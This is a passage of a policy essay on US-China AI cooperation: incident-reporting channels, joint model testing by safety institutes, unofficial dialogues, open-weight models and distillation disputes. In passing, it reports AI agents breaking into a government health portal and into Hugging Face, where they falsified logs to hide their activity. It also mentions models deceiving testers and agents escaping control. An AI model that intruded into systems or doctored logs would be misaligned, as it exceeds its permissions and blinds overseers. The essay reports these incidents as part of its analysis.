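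The pledges may still be useful even if neither side can detect a breach. An American or Chinese officer who opposes automating a weapon can cite the president's commitment. Sullivan also valued the Lima statement as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI. But the pledges would be weak protection against a government that had decided to cheat.

### What to report, and when

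An incident channel is easier to treat as an exchange, because each side can see whether a message has arrived, though not whether the other had anything to report.

The threshold determines how often this problem arises. Experts interviewed by VOA proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger could be unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thought that anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

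A lower reporting threshold produces more messages and reveals more about each side's weaknesses, but it also makes persistent silence easier to detect. If each country independently discovers 30% of the other's reportable incidents, a partner that fails to report one incident has a 30% chance of being caught. That chance rises to 76% with four unreported incidents and 97% with ten. A channel that only covers disasters might carry one message in a decade, so neither side would learn whether the other was keeping its word. Frequent reports of smaller incidents would give them the kind of record that strategic trust depends on.

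If American companies run many more agents than Chinese companies do, the United States will report more incidents even if both countries report honestly. American officials could wrongly conclude that China was making less effort to report, and Chinese officials that the United States was less competent. Equivalence would therefore have to mean that both countries follow the same reporting rule, however many warnings each one sends.

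A government can't warn another about an AI incident it doesn't know about. Triolo points out that both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, has also called for mandatory reporting, and wants the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident. If American officials knew only what newspapers had reported, they could do little to answer a Chinese request for an explanation.

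### The Australian portal

An incident in Australia shows how long a warning can take even without hostility between governments. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health data in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, one to three months later, and the Australian government was told on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after that.

| Stage | Shortest possible delay | Longest possible delay |
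|---|---|---|
| From the agent's entry to the company's discovery | 32 days | 91 days |
| From the company's discovery to the government learning of it | 10 days | 40 days |
| From entry to the government learning of it | 72 days | 101 days |

(The first two rows do not add up to the third, because an earlier discovery shortens the first stage and lengthens the second.)

Suppose the same thing had happened to a Chinese portal, and Washington had promised to pass on any warning within a day. That promise alone might have saved no time, because the day would have started only when Washington heard from the company. If OpenAI had also been obliged to tell Washington within a day, Beijing could have heard within two days of the discovery instead of 10 to 40. But at least a month would still have passed since the agent got in. To discover break-ins sooner, companies would have to watch their agents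 more closely, which can be hard when the agents interfere with the evidence. VOA describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

During such a gap, the country that suffers the intrusion may find it first. If Chinese investigators had traced the intrusion to American servers in July and asked Washington for an explanation, American officials could honestly have denied knowing about it. When the company found the cause in August, the denial would have looked like a lie. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either country would assure the other in such a case that it was not being deliberately attacked.

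The two governments therefore need to use the channel for questions as well as warnings. A country that asks a question knows that a reply is due and can see when none comes. The governments could agree to give a first answer within, say, 12 hours, even if only to say that they were checking, and to preserve the relevant logs. Each country could then judge the other by how it handled inquiries, without having to know about every incident on the other side.

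### What a silent partner loses

When an incident affects the other country, the side responsible has its own reason to disclose it. Suppose an American AI agent has entered a Chinese system without Beijing's knowledge. Suppose also that the embarrassment of admitting this would harm Washington by 8 points, and Chinese retaliation would harm it by 100. If Washington keeps quiet, there is a 40% chance that Beijing discovers the intrusion. If Beijing does, there is a 25% chance that it mistakes the intrusion for an attack and retaliates. The expected harm from silence is therefore 10 points, compared with 8 from disclosure, so Washington does better to warn Beijing, assuming a prompt explanation prevents retaliation.

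If Beijing has only a 20% chance of discovering the intrusion, Washington's expected loss from silence is 5 points, and it does better to say nothing. Each country can therefore encourage the other to be candid by improving its own ability to detect intrusions. A state that could detect very few intrusions would get few warnings, although it would need them most.

Incidents that stay within one country are harder to include in the exchange. If a Chinese laboratory finds that a model has been deceiving its testers, a warning would help American developers look for the same fault, but China would receive nothing directly in return. China would have reason to send such a warning mainly if it expected similar ones from the United States.

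If one government fails to report AI incidents, the obvious punishment is for the other to withhold its own reports. This is a credible response for faults a government finds at home, because it deprives the partner of useful information and does the government itself little harm. But withholding a warning about an intrusion that the partner might mistake for an attack makes no sense, because the government would put itself at risk to punish its partner.

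Governments also suspend communication channels to protest unrelated events. In August 2022 China suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Suspending an AI incident channel in a crisis would remove it when a misunderstanding was most dangerous. Washington and Beijing would do better to agree not to close the channel over disputes about Taiwan, chips or anything else. They could still respond to poor reporting by sharing less about domestic faults.

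Triolo thinks a channel could survive periods of tension, but that its durability will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. If one side warns the other that an agent exploited a particular weakness, the recipient's intelligence service also learns about the weakness. The sender could reduce this risk by first reporting only that an accident has happened and which systems it affected, then explaining how the agent exploited the weakness after engineers have fixed it.

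### A bargain or a regular exchange of expertise

The two governments could try to negotiate stronger commitments. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo suggests a crisis-management mechanism, with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft.

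MacCarthy and Schonander consider both ideas too ambitious. They propose that technical experts from the two governments meet regularly and share what they know, with neither side's concessions depending on the other's. The experts would start with a few risks that both countries recognise, namely AI help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. They would compare ways to test for these risks before a model is released, and ways to reduce them.

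Export controls, China's support for open-weight models, and Chinese access to the most capable American models would stay off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander reject an exchange in which the United States offers better chips if China restricts its open models. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Each government would adopt the safety measures it thinks sensible, regardless of what the other decides.

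This would avoid the problem in Geneva, because neither side has a reason to withhold safety talks as a bargaining chip if the talks earn no concessions. Nor would the experts have to decide whether an American test for cyber abilities was worth as much as a Chinese method for preventing errors.

It resembles diffuse reciprocity, but only if each side would eventually lose interest when the other contributed nothing. With two participants, each could fairly easily notice this, for example if Chinese experts attended ten meetings and only took notes. Both sides would be strongly tempted to keep track of what each had contributed, particularly in Washington. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was leading, and Bessent's November speech called for a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". An American official who shares a valuable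 test may therefore have to explain what the country got in return.

Regular sharing would also not be enough to run an incident channel. MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge that the two sides might commit to contacting each other about urgent developments. But a warning is useful only if both sides know what counts as urgent and how soon to call, and they have to negotiate those rules. The rules are modest and burden each side about equally, so negotiating them is a much smaller task than negotiating limits on AI development. The governments could settle the rules by formal agreement and leave the exchange of test methods to the experts, and neither arrangement would have to depend on the other.

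Some Chinese scholars doubt that the United States wants an equal exchange. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that he sees American policy as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping the technological lead (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). If Chinese leaders share that view, they may tolerate warnings about accidents but resist anything that looks like advice to slow down.

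### Who can speak for each state

Bessent and He have led the preparations for the AI dialogue. Both are senior enough to reach their presidents, but they usually deal with each other on trade, which makes it harder to keep AI safety separate from tariffs and chips. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's highest body, to the first meeting. They recommend that the United States match his rank and that both sides also bring technical experts. A senior politician can commit the government but may not understand a warning, while an engineer who understands it may lack the authority to reply.

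The United States also has to decide who is in charge. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in November Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for failing to blacklist a company suspected of smuggling chips. If two departments gave Beijing different accounts of the same incident, Chinese officials might reasonably believe neither.

For the channel to work, each country would need an office that receives reports from companies, has staff who can judge them, and is allowed to send a first message without waiting for the president's approval. Triolo suggests that existing AI safety bodies or new regulators could house these staff. As of 17 November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain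 Unclear* (2026).

The two militaries have made more progress. In November, a Pentagon director responsible for China met the deputy head of a Chinese military office that deals with the Americas. Neither official could have committed their president to anything, but each now knows whom to contact in the other military.

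## Shared safety testing and safety research

Nine countries and the European Union already test AI models together and publish their methods. In November 2024, the AI safety institutes and similar offices of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025 and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

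This network is the closest governments have come to diffuse reciprocity in AI. Members contribute staff, translations, software and test questions, and outsiders can read the reports. No published rule sets how much a member must contribute or what happens if it contributes nothing.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, just after finishing their first guide to good practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as advice for independent evaluators. The guide covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable and get a model to show its full ability.

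### Three joint tests

| Test | Subject | Members named as taking part |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, languages and made-up answers | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | All except the United States |
| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cyberattacks | All except the United States |

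The first test was a small pilot on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The three institutes learned that minor differences in procedure could change the results. In the second test, members gave two open-weight models translated prompts in ten languages. How well the models' safeguards worked depended on the language and the kind of harm.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on the third test. The British institute led the work on cyberattacks, and Singapore's led the work on fraud and leaks. For fraud and leaks, the members assembled 158 tasks, half on each risk, mostly from public collections. Some tasks were explicit instructions to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that the agent could handle badly. For example, an agent asked to post the tweets in a file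 might find that one contained a password. It passed if it left the password out or asked the user what to do, and failed if it posted the password or refused the whole job.

The members translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore then ran them on two agents, one built on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open-weight model. Seah and colleagues don't name either model. Two other models judged whether each run was safe, and human annotators checked those judgments. If every task ran in all nine languages on both agents, there were 2,844 runs to check.

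The members mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so they put little weight on the scores. Some of the public collections used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, such as a mailbox, but its replies varied from run to run. The members instead wrote tools with fixed behavior, which let them compare languages fairly. In deciding how much of a tool's code to translate, they agreed to follow the habits of programmers in each language as far as possible.

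Singapore and South Korea later tested agents together on 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. Singapore AISI reports that agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled private data, so a test that only checks task completion would miss these errors.

### Who contributed most

Singapore and the UK did the most in the third test, since they led the two halves and most of the analysis. Ranking the other members is harder, because a member that wrote few tasks may still have contributed something important that few others could. Kenya wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks (13%), or 6% of the fraud and leak tasks combined, but it also supplied one of the nine languages, and few other members could have checked an agent's Kiswahili.

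Nobody seems to have needed an exact figure. Each member that prepared one language got to see how agents behaved in eight others, which would have taken far more work to find out alone. The reports also credit people and institutes by name, which works as a rough version of the public register discussed earlier because other institutes can see who took part and who did not. However, the reports don't show what a member kept to itself, such as a better test or a dangerous weakness it had found in a model.

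The published credits also don't show who controlled the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports of all three tests to list what each of the ten members did. The institutes that led a test also ran the models. Kenya moved from checking answers in the second test to designing tasks in the third, but the paper found no record of it running a model in either. This doesn't prove that Kenya couldn't repeat the test by itself. However, in the twelve African evaluation projects also covered in the paper, teams that designed a test without controlling the computing, funding or model access behind it were at most partly independent. A member in that position gains knowledge from the exchange, but has to rely on the leading members to keep running tests on subjects it cares about.

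### When the United States changed course

The United States helped found the network but later took a different view of its purpose. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a turn away from "safety". The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other nine members as participants in the second joint test, and Seah and colleagues list the same nine for the third.

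The United States stayed in the network, though. It hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025 and helped write the network's list of agreed testing practices. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the standards agency that houses the American centre, states that the aim of US participation is to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It adds that the agreed practices reflect much of the centre's own work. The guide that members completed in July also builds on an American document.

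The American contribution shifted from joint testing to writing the rules, where the United States gains directly if others adopt its methods. The other nine members carried on without any public attempt to punish the United States. They could do this because the tests on fraud and leaks relied on public test questions and Singapore's own software, which no single member could take away.

The UK had been testing some American models before release since 2024, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities judged them secure. Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

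The administration reversed the decision in October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. It mentions no British concession in return. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

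The UK had no good way to retaliate. It could have stopped telling American companies about the faults it found in their models, but British people use those models too. Its institute probably has some influence because its testing is useful to the companies and to Washington, but that did not stop Washington from cutting off access.

The most sensitive testing has stayed national. NIST (2026) describes agreements that let the American centre test models in classified facilities, with developers often providing versions whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. A partner that received such a model could do serious damage with it, so even close allies are unlikely to share such models freely.

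### The International AI Safety Report

Governments share published knowledge much more readily, even with rivals. The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work, and the British government has funded it. The EU, the UN and thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the May 2024 interim version. More than 100 experts wrote the latest edition.

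The report is free to read, so a country that contributed nothing gets as much from it as one that sent its best scientists. This matters less than it would in a tariff bargain, because contributors give up some time but no secrets, and one government can read the report without taking anything from the others. The arrangement depends more on someone being willing to pay for the staff than on every country contributing.

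Other groups now produce similar work. In 2025, scientists from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. A UN panel of 40 researchers published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. Finlay (2026) argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that these efforts have mostly run separately and that the UN panel should work with the network of institutes. That would give the panel better evidence, but it might be awkward for a network whose largest member says it takes part to counter authoritarian governments.

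### What is safer to share with a rival

A review of published research gives a rival little that it couldn't have found for itself, but new research might give it much more. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four kinds of work on whether cooperation would make AI in general more capable, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opening to do harm. The table gives the ratings.

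| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

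Protocols are the best suited to cooperation because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. For instance, two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident without discussing how either builds its models. The main danger is that one of them will push for a standard that favors its own companies.

Verification research also does little to make models more capable, since it aims to confirm existing claims. For example, a method for checking how much computation a training run used doesn't improve the model. But engineers designing a check for a particular chip may need to know how the chip works, and a dishonest partner could hide a flaw in the check that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Both governments would also have reason to search carefully for flaws, because each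 would eventually rely on the tools.

Evaluations are riskier because of elicitation, the techniques testers use to find the most a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers need such techniques to avoid underrating a dangerous model, but anyone who wants a more capable model can use them too. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a precise test for that ability to measure progress. And people who write tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks need to know a lot about those subjects.

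Shared infrastructure ranges from testing software to a jointly owned computing centre, and the risks differ. A partner could use the computing centre to train a harmful model. Sharing software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which the network used in its pilot, gives away very little.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, based on argument rather than measurement. They also leave out the benefits of sharing. A test that finds a catastrophic fault could be worth sharing despite a moderate risk, and a protocol that is perfectly safe to share could change nothing. The broad categories also hide large differences. Evaluations include both tests for biased answers and tests for help with making a virus, but only the virus tests would worry a security agency.

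American and Chinese scientists already collaborate on AI safety research without waiting for their governments to agree on terms. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook the UK in 2017 as the leading source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. Most American papers in the field still have no foreign author.

### Common ground on paper

Governments are more likely to cooperate on risks that both already worry about. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents, including laws, draft laws, company policies and papers released with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own public.

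Researchers who could read both languages labelled each passage in the documents by the risk or form of regulation it discussed. Two of them then separately judged whether the American and Chinese positions on each subject overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and discussed any disagreements. They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. The positions were especially close on how much users should be told about an AI system, and the researchers also reported common ground on making systems reliable.

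The two countries may have less in common now than when Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, because many of the American passages came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two governments can also describe a risk in similar words but disagree about how to respond or whether to discuss it with each other. The comparison is therefore more useful for choosing what to discuss than for predicting whether the governments will reach an agreement.

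### The unofficial dialogues

American and Chinese experts have met regularly without waiting for official talks. Participants in these meetings, known as Track II dialogues, cannot commit their governments to anything. The longest-running one on AI is between the Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They have held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from the Tsinghua centre.

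Their most concrete product is a glossary, first published in August 2024, that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Each side explains what it means by a term, so the contributions match almost entry by entry without bargaining. A glossary can prevent misunderstandings like the one over "central storage" in the 1991 nuclear pledges, provided officials use it.

Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together leading scientists from China and the West since 2023. In March 2024 they met in Beijing and agreed on red lines that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human approval. At a later meeting in Venice, they singled out verification as a subject for joint research.

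The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued through the pandemic, the trade war and two changes of American president. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an annual essay contest, attributes its survival partly to funding from private foundations, which means neither government can end the meetings by cutting a budget. But the same distance from government limits the dialogue's influence. There is no procedure for adopting the glossary's definitions into American standards, and the Americans who attend mostly have little contact with those who advise Congress on competition with China. Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes some Western colleagues wonder whether the opinions they hear are personal or official.

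Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, argues that the talks are needed because a malfunction in one country's AI could look like an attack to the other. She wants experts to discuss testing methods as well as incidents, and criticises Washington for treating China only as a rival in AI. An American official could reply that Beijing's talks with Washington in 2024 quickly turned to chip controls.

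### AI safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) sets out the idea of "AI safety in parallel", which MacCarthy and Schonander borrowed for their plan. Each country would take its own precautions regardless of the other's. The two governments would tell each other about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, while unofficial dialogues can cover less sensitive subjects.

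Sheehan opposes giving China better chips in exchange for more safety work. He thinks AI safety is too hard a problem to solve half-heartedly as a favour to another country, and that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to discuss chips. A government rewarded for safety work would also have reason to do whatever looked best to the country rewarding it, which might not be what made its models safer.

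Sheehan expects both countries to learn something. The United States has researched the safety of advanced AI for longer. China has spent four years regulating AI in detail, with compulsory registration and testing of models, and he thinks Americans could learn from its regulators' methods without copying the censorship.

As in MacCarthy and Schonander's plan, only the exchange of information could become reciprocal, not the precautions themselves. In Gan's model of a pause, by contrast, safety research is matched and so can be reciprocal.

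The plan is weakest for precautions that slow a developer down. If each country would take such a precaution only when its rival did too, parallel effort leaves both without it. Sheehan partly answers this by arguing that talking about precautions keeps each side from assuming that the other has none. He says a dialogue often makes clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. That seems plausible for experts who question each other in detail, but a government could send excellent scientists and then ignore their advice. Sheehan accepts that the approach guarantees nothing and may not be enough as AI advances.

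### When research is worth giving away

Sheehan offers a rough test for which techniques to share. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Whether he is right depends on how much the gain in safety matters compared with the gain in capability.

Suppose Chinese AI has a 2% chance this year of causing an accident in which the United States would lose 1,000 points, for an expected loss of 20 points. A technique that cuts the risk by a quarter would reduce that loss by 5 points. Suppose also that the United States loses 1 point by explaining the technique, that the technique improves Chinese AI by 2%, and that the United States loses 1 point of advantage for each 1% improvement. The United States then loses 3 points by sharing and saves 5, so it gains even if China never shares anything in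 return. If it lost 3 points for each 1% improvement instead, it would lose 7 by sharing and would need something worth more than 2 points in return.

This is the case described earlier in which the sender gains more than it loses by sharing, so it needs no promise of return. It is most likely for faults whose effects cross borders, such as an agent that escapes control and spreads through foreign networks. A technique that only protected Chinese users from bad medical advice would do much less for Americans, so sharing it would have to be justified by goodwill or the hope of a later return.

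In a Cold War precedent from the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, so Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

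AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from the systems they make safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models better behaved and much more useful. A rival might adopt the part that makes models useful and skip the part that makes them safe. In the example, the United States would lose its 3 points and save nothing. If the two effects can't be separated, the outlook is better, because a developer that adopts the technique for its usefulness also gets the safety.

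A rival that receives a safety technique may also use its model more because the model is safer. If the technique cuts the risk of each use by a quarter and the rival uses the model a third more, the total risk is unchanged (0.75 × 4/3 = 1). Sharing the technique would then have given the rival a more widely used product without making the sender any safer.

### Sharing methods and keeping models private

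Critics of cooperation argue that such sharing helps a rival advance. Supporters usually reply that governments can share their methods without revealing their models or weaknesses. The Canadian institute has argued for a similar approach, which it calls selective disclosure. As UK AISI summarises it, evaluators should be as open as possible about what they tested and how, but withhold test questions on biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber threats and the details of attacks that defeat a model's safeguards. Withholding test questions also keeps them useful, since a developer could train its model on published questions and score well without making the model safer.

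The reply works well for much of what the network shares. Advice on scoring, keeping logs or comparing languages gives a rival almost no help in building a better model. The reply works less well for elicitation, which is a method but can raise performance directly. The distinction between methods and models is therefore a poor guide to what is safe to share for some of the most valuable work. A government deciding what to send would do better to ask what the recipient could do with each item. Sheehan suggests sharing general approaches to testing when the details are too risky, though these are less useful to somebody who has to run a test.

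Withholding the test questions makes the exchange harder to check. If China tells American experts that a model passed a secret test on biological weapons, the experts can't tell whether the test was any good. Researchers have built early versions of secure computing environments that let one party run a test on another's model while keeping the test data private. Both sides would have to trust the equipment, an obstacle that inspectors in a data centre also face.

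A test that a country does hand over is easier to judge. The recipient can run it on its own models and see whether it finds anything, so a government that passed on worthless material would soon get a reputation for it. But the recipient can't see whether the sender uses the test at home or acts on the results.

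## Open publication and open-weight models

Publication is the loosest form of exchange in AI research. A laboratory that publishes a new method gives it to every other laboratory, including rivals, without tracking who uses it. Until about 2022, leading American companies published much of what they learned. They have since become far more secretive, while Chinese companies have released some of the world's most popular models for free. This makes AI science a useful test of diffuse reciprocity, because one group of contributors cut back and the others could have done the same.

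### What laboratories used to publish

Some of the shared knowledge came from the United States and China together. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that Bill Gates set up in 1998. In 2015, Chinese researchers there, paid by Microsoft, published a design called residual networks that anyone could use. In this design, each layer adds a correction to its input instead of producing a whole new output. The design let developers train much deeper networks, and nearly all large language models still use it.

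Fist, Khan and colleagues give two later examples in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. In 2020 OpenAI described the architecture, data and training method of its GPT-3 model in detail. In 2022 Google published scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model improves as developers increase its size, training data and training computation.

Google's published findings were valuable to its competitors, who could use them to train better models with the same amount of computation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Google's results gave developers a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, a developer with the same amount of computation should train a model with 51 billion parameters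 on about a trillion tokens. Such a model would perform better than GPT-3 and cost less than a third as much to run.

Companies then began to disclose less. OpenAI left the model's size, architecture and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that American companies had begun sharing less of their latest research as computing grew more expensive. Fist and colleagues describe public disclosure about the science of AI as minimal and note that the law requires almost none of it.

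They want companies to voluntarily resume publishing general findings. They argue that most frontier companies in both countries probably know these findings already, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. They would exempt recent breakthroughs that companies outside the United States lack. Publication on these terms would mainly help governments and outside scientists. Rival laboratories would gain little, so it would restore only part of the old exchange.

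### Chinese open-weight models in 2026

Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot usually publish a model's weights with a technical report, while most of the best American models stay closed. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia release some open-weight models too, but Chan thinks American companies have less commercial reason to release strong ones.

In April 2026, Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones. That summer, the AI Futures Project estimated the gap at four to eight months. The gap may soon grow. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu (Z.ai) is behind schedule with GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing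 power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A model that trails by half a year can still do much of the work customers need. Airbnb's chief executive has said the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because the model is fast and cheap.

A leading laboratory has less use for a model weaker than its own, but it can learn from the report released with the model. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they have put more effort into doing the same work with less computation. A standard language model compares each word with all the words before it, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's sparse attention makes fewer comparisons by checking each word against only some of the earlier ones. Moonshot has published another method,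 for documents of up to a million tokens.

Users of a free model also get its weaknesses. Chan cites American government tests in which Chinese models were easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safety rules.

### Who gives and who takes

No single measure captures the whole exchange. The table shows four things that cross between the two countries.

| What is shared | Evidence | Who gives more |
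|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of methods | American companies publish less than in 2020, while Chinese ones publish reports with their models | Probably China |
| Open-weight models | Chinese models lead American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and developers build more new models on them | China |
| Answers from closed models | Chinese developers train their own models on them, in some cases allegedly without permission | The United States, partly against its companies' will |
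| Jointly written papers | Americans and Chinese collaborate more than any other pair of nationalities, but less than they did in 2018 | Both |

Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an automated system may download the same model thousands of times, while a company may download it once and serve millions of customers with it. The number of new models that developers build from an existing one is a better sign that people find it useful, and Chinese models also lead by that measure.

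Authorship is just as hard to interpret. Chan notes that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022, but nationality does not show which country's laboratory employed them. The trend in joint papers is clearer. According to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, the number of US-Chinese papers has dropped since 2018, when the US Justice Department began a campaign against Chinese espionage that led to investigations of many scientists. Chinese collaboration with the European Union kept growing.

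An open-weight release can also help some American companies and hurt others. When a start-up in California builds on Qwen instead of paying for an American model, the start-up saves money and an American developer loses a sale. The US government could reasonably see the release as a gift to American industry or as competition with it.

### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher) and trains another model (the student) to give similar answers. This saves computation because the student learns from finished solutions instead of finding them itself. Distillation cannot reproduce everything the teacher can do or remove the need for advanced chips, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* points out. Developers worldwide use it, and it isn't illegal.

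American companies complained publicly about Chinese distillation before their government did. By April 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each described large campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was querying their models. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory, which AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) summarises. The agencies said Chinese developers had been extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They accused the developers of breaking the companies' terms of use and of buying premium subscriptions in bulk to share among their teams.

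A company can see who sends questions but not what they do with the answers, so a distiller can look like an ordinary busy customer. A developer running 1,000 accounts that each send 1,000 questions a day would collect ten million answers in ten days, although no account would need to send more questions than a program that writes software all day.

For now, outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. The companies making the accusations rely on their own records and compete with the firms they accuse. Global Times complains in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory named six Chinese developers without supplying proof, while conceding that distillation is a legitimate technique. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 to improvements in the model's architecture, not to distillation.

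The best independent evidence is a Reuters review, published by The Straits Times in November, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records. It found that Chinese firms and universities used American models to write training material for Qwen and other systems, and that Beijing encouraged distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. This shows that the practice is common and open. The review is much weaker evidence about the covert campaigns, because researchers who use false accounts are unlikely to disclose them in such records.

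Distillation does not account for all of China's progress. Chan considers the distillation campaigns serious but thinks that distillation can improve a model only so far. He also points to published Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

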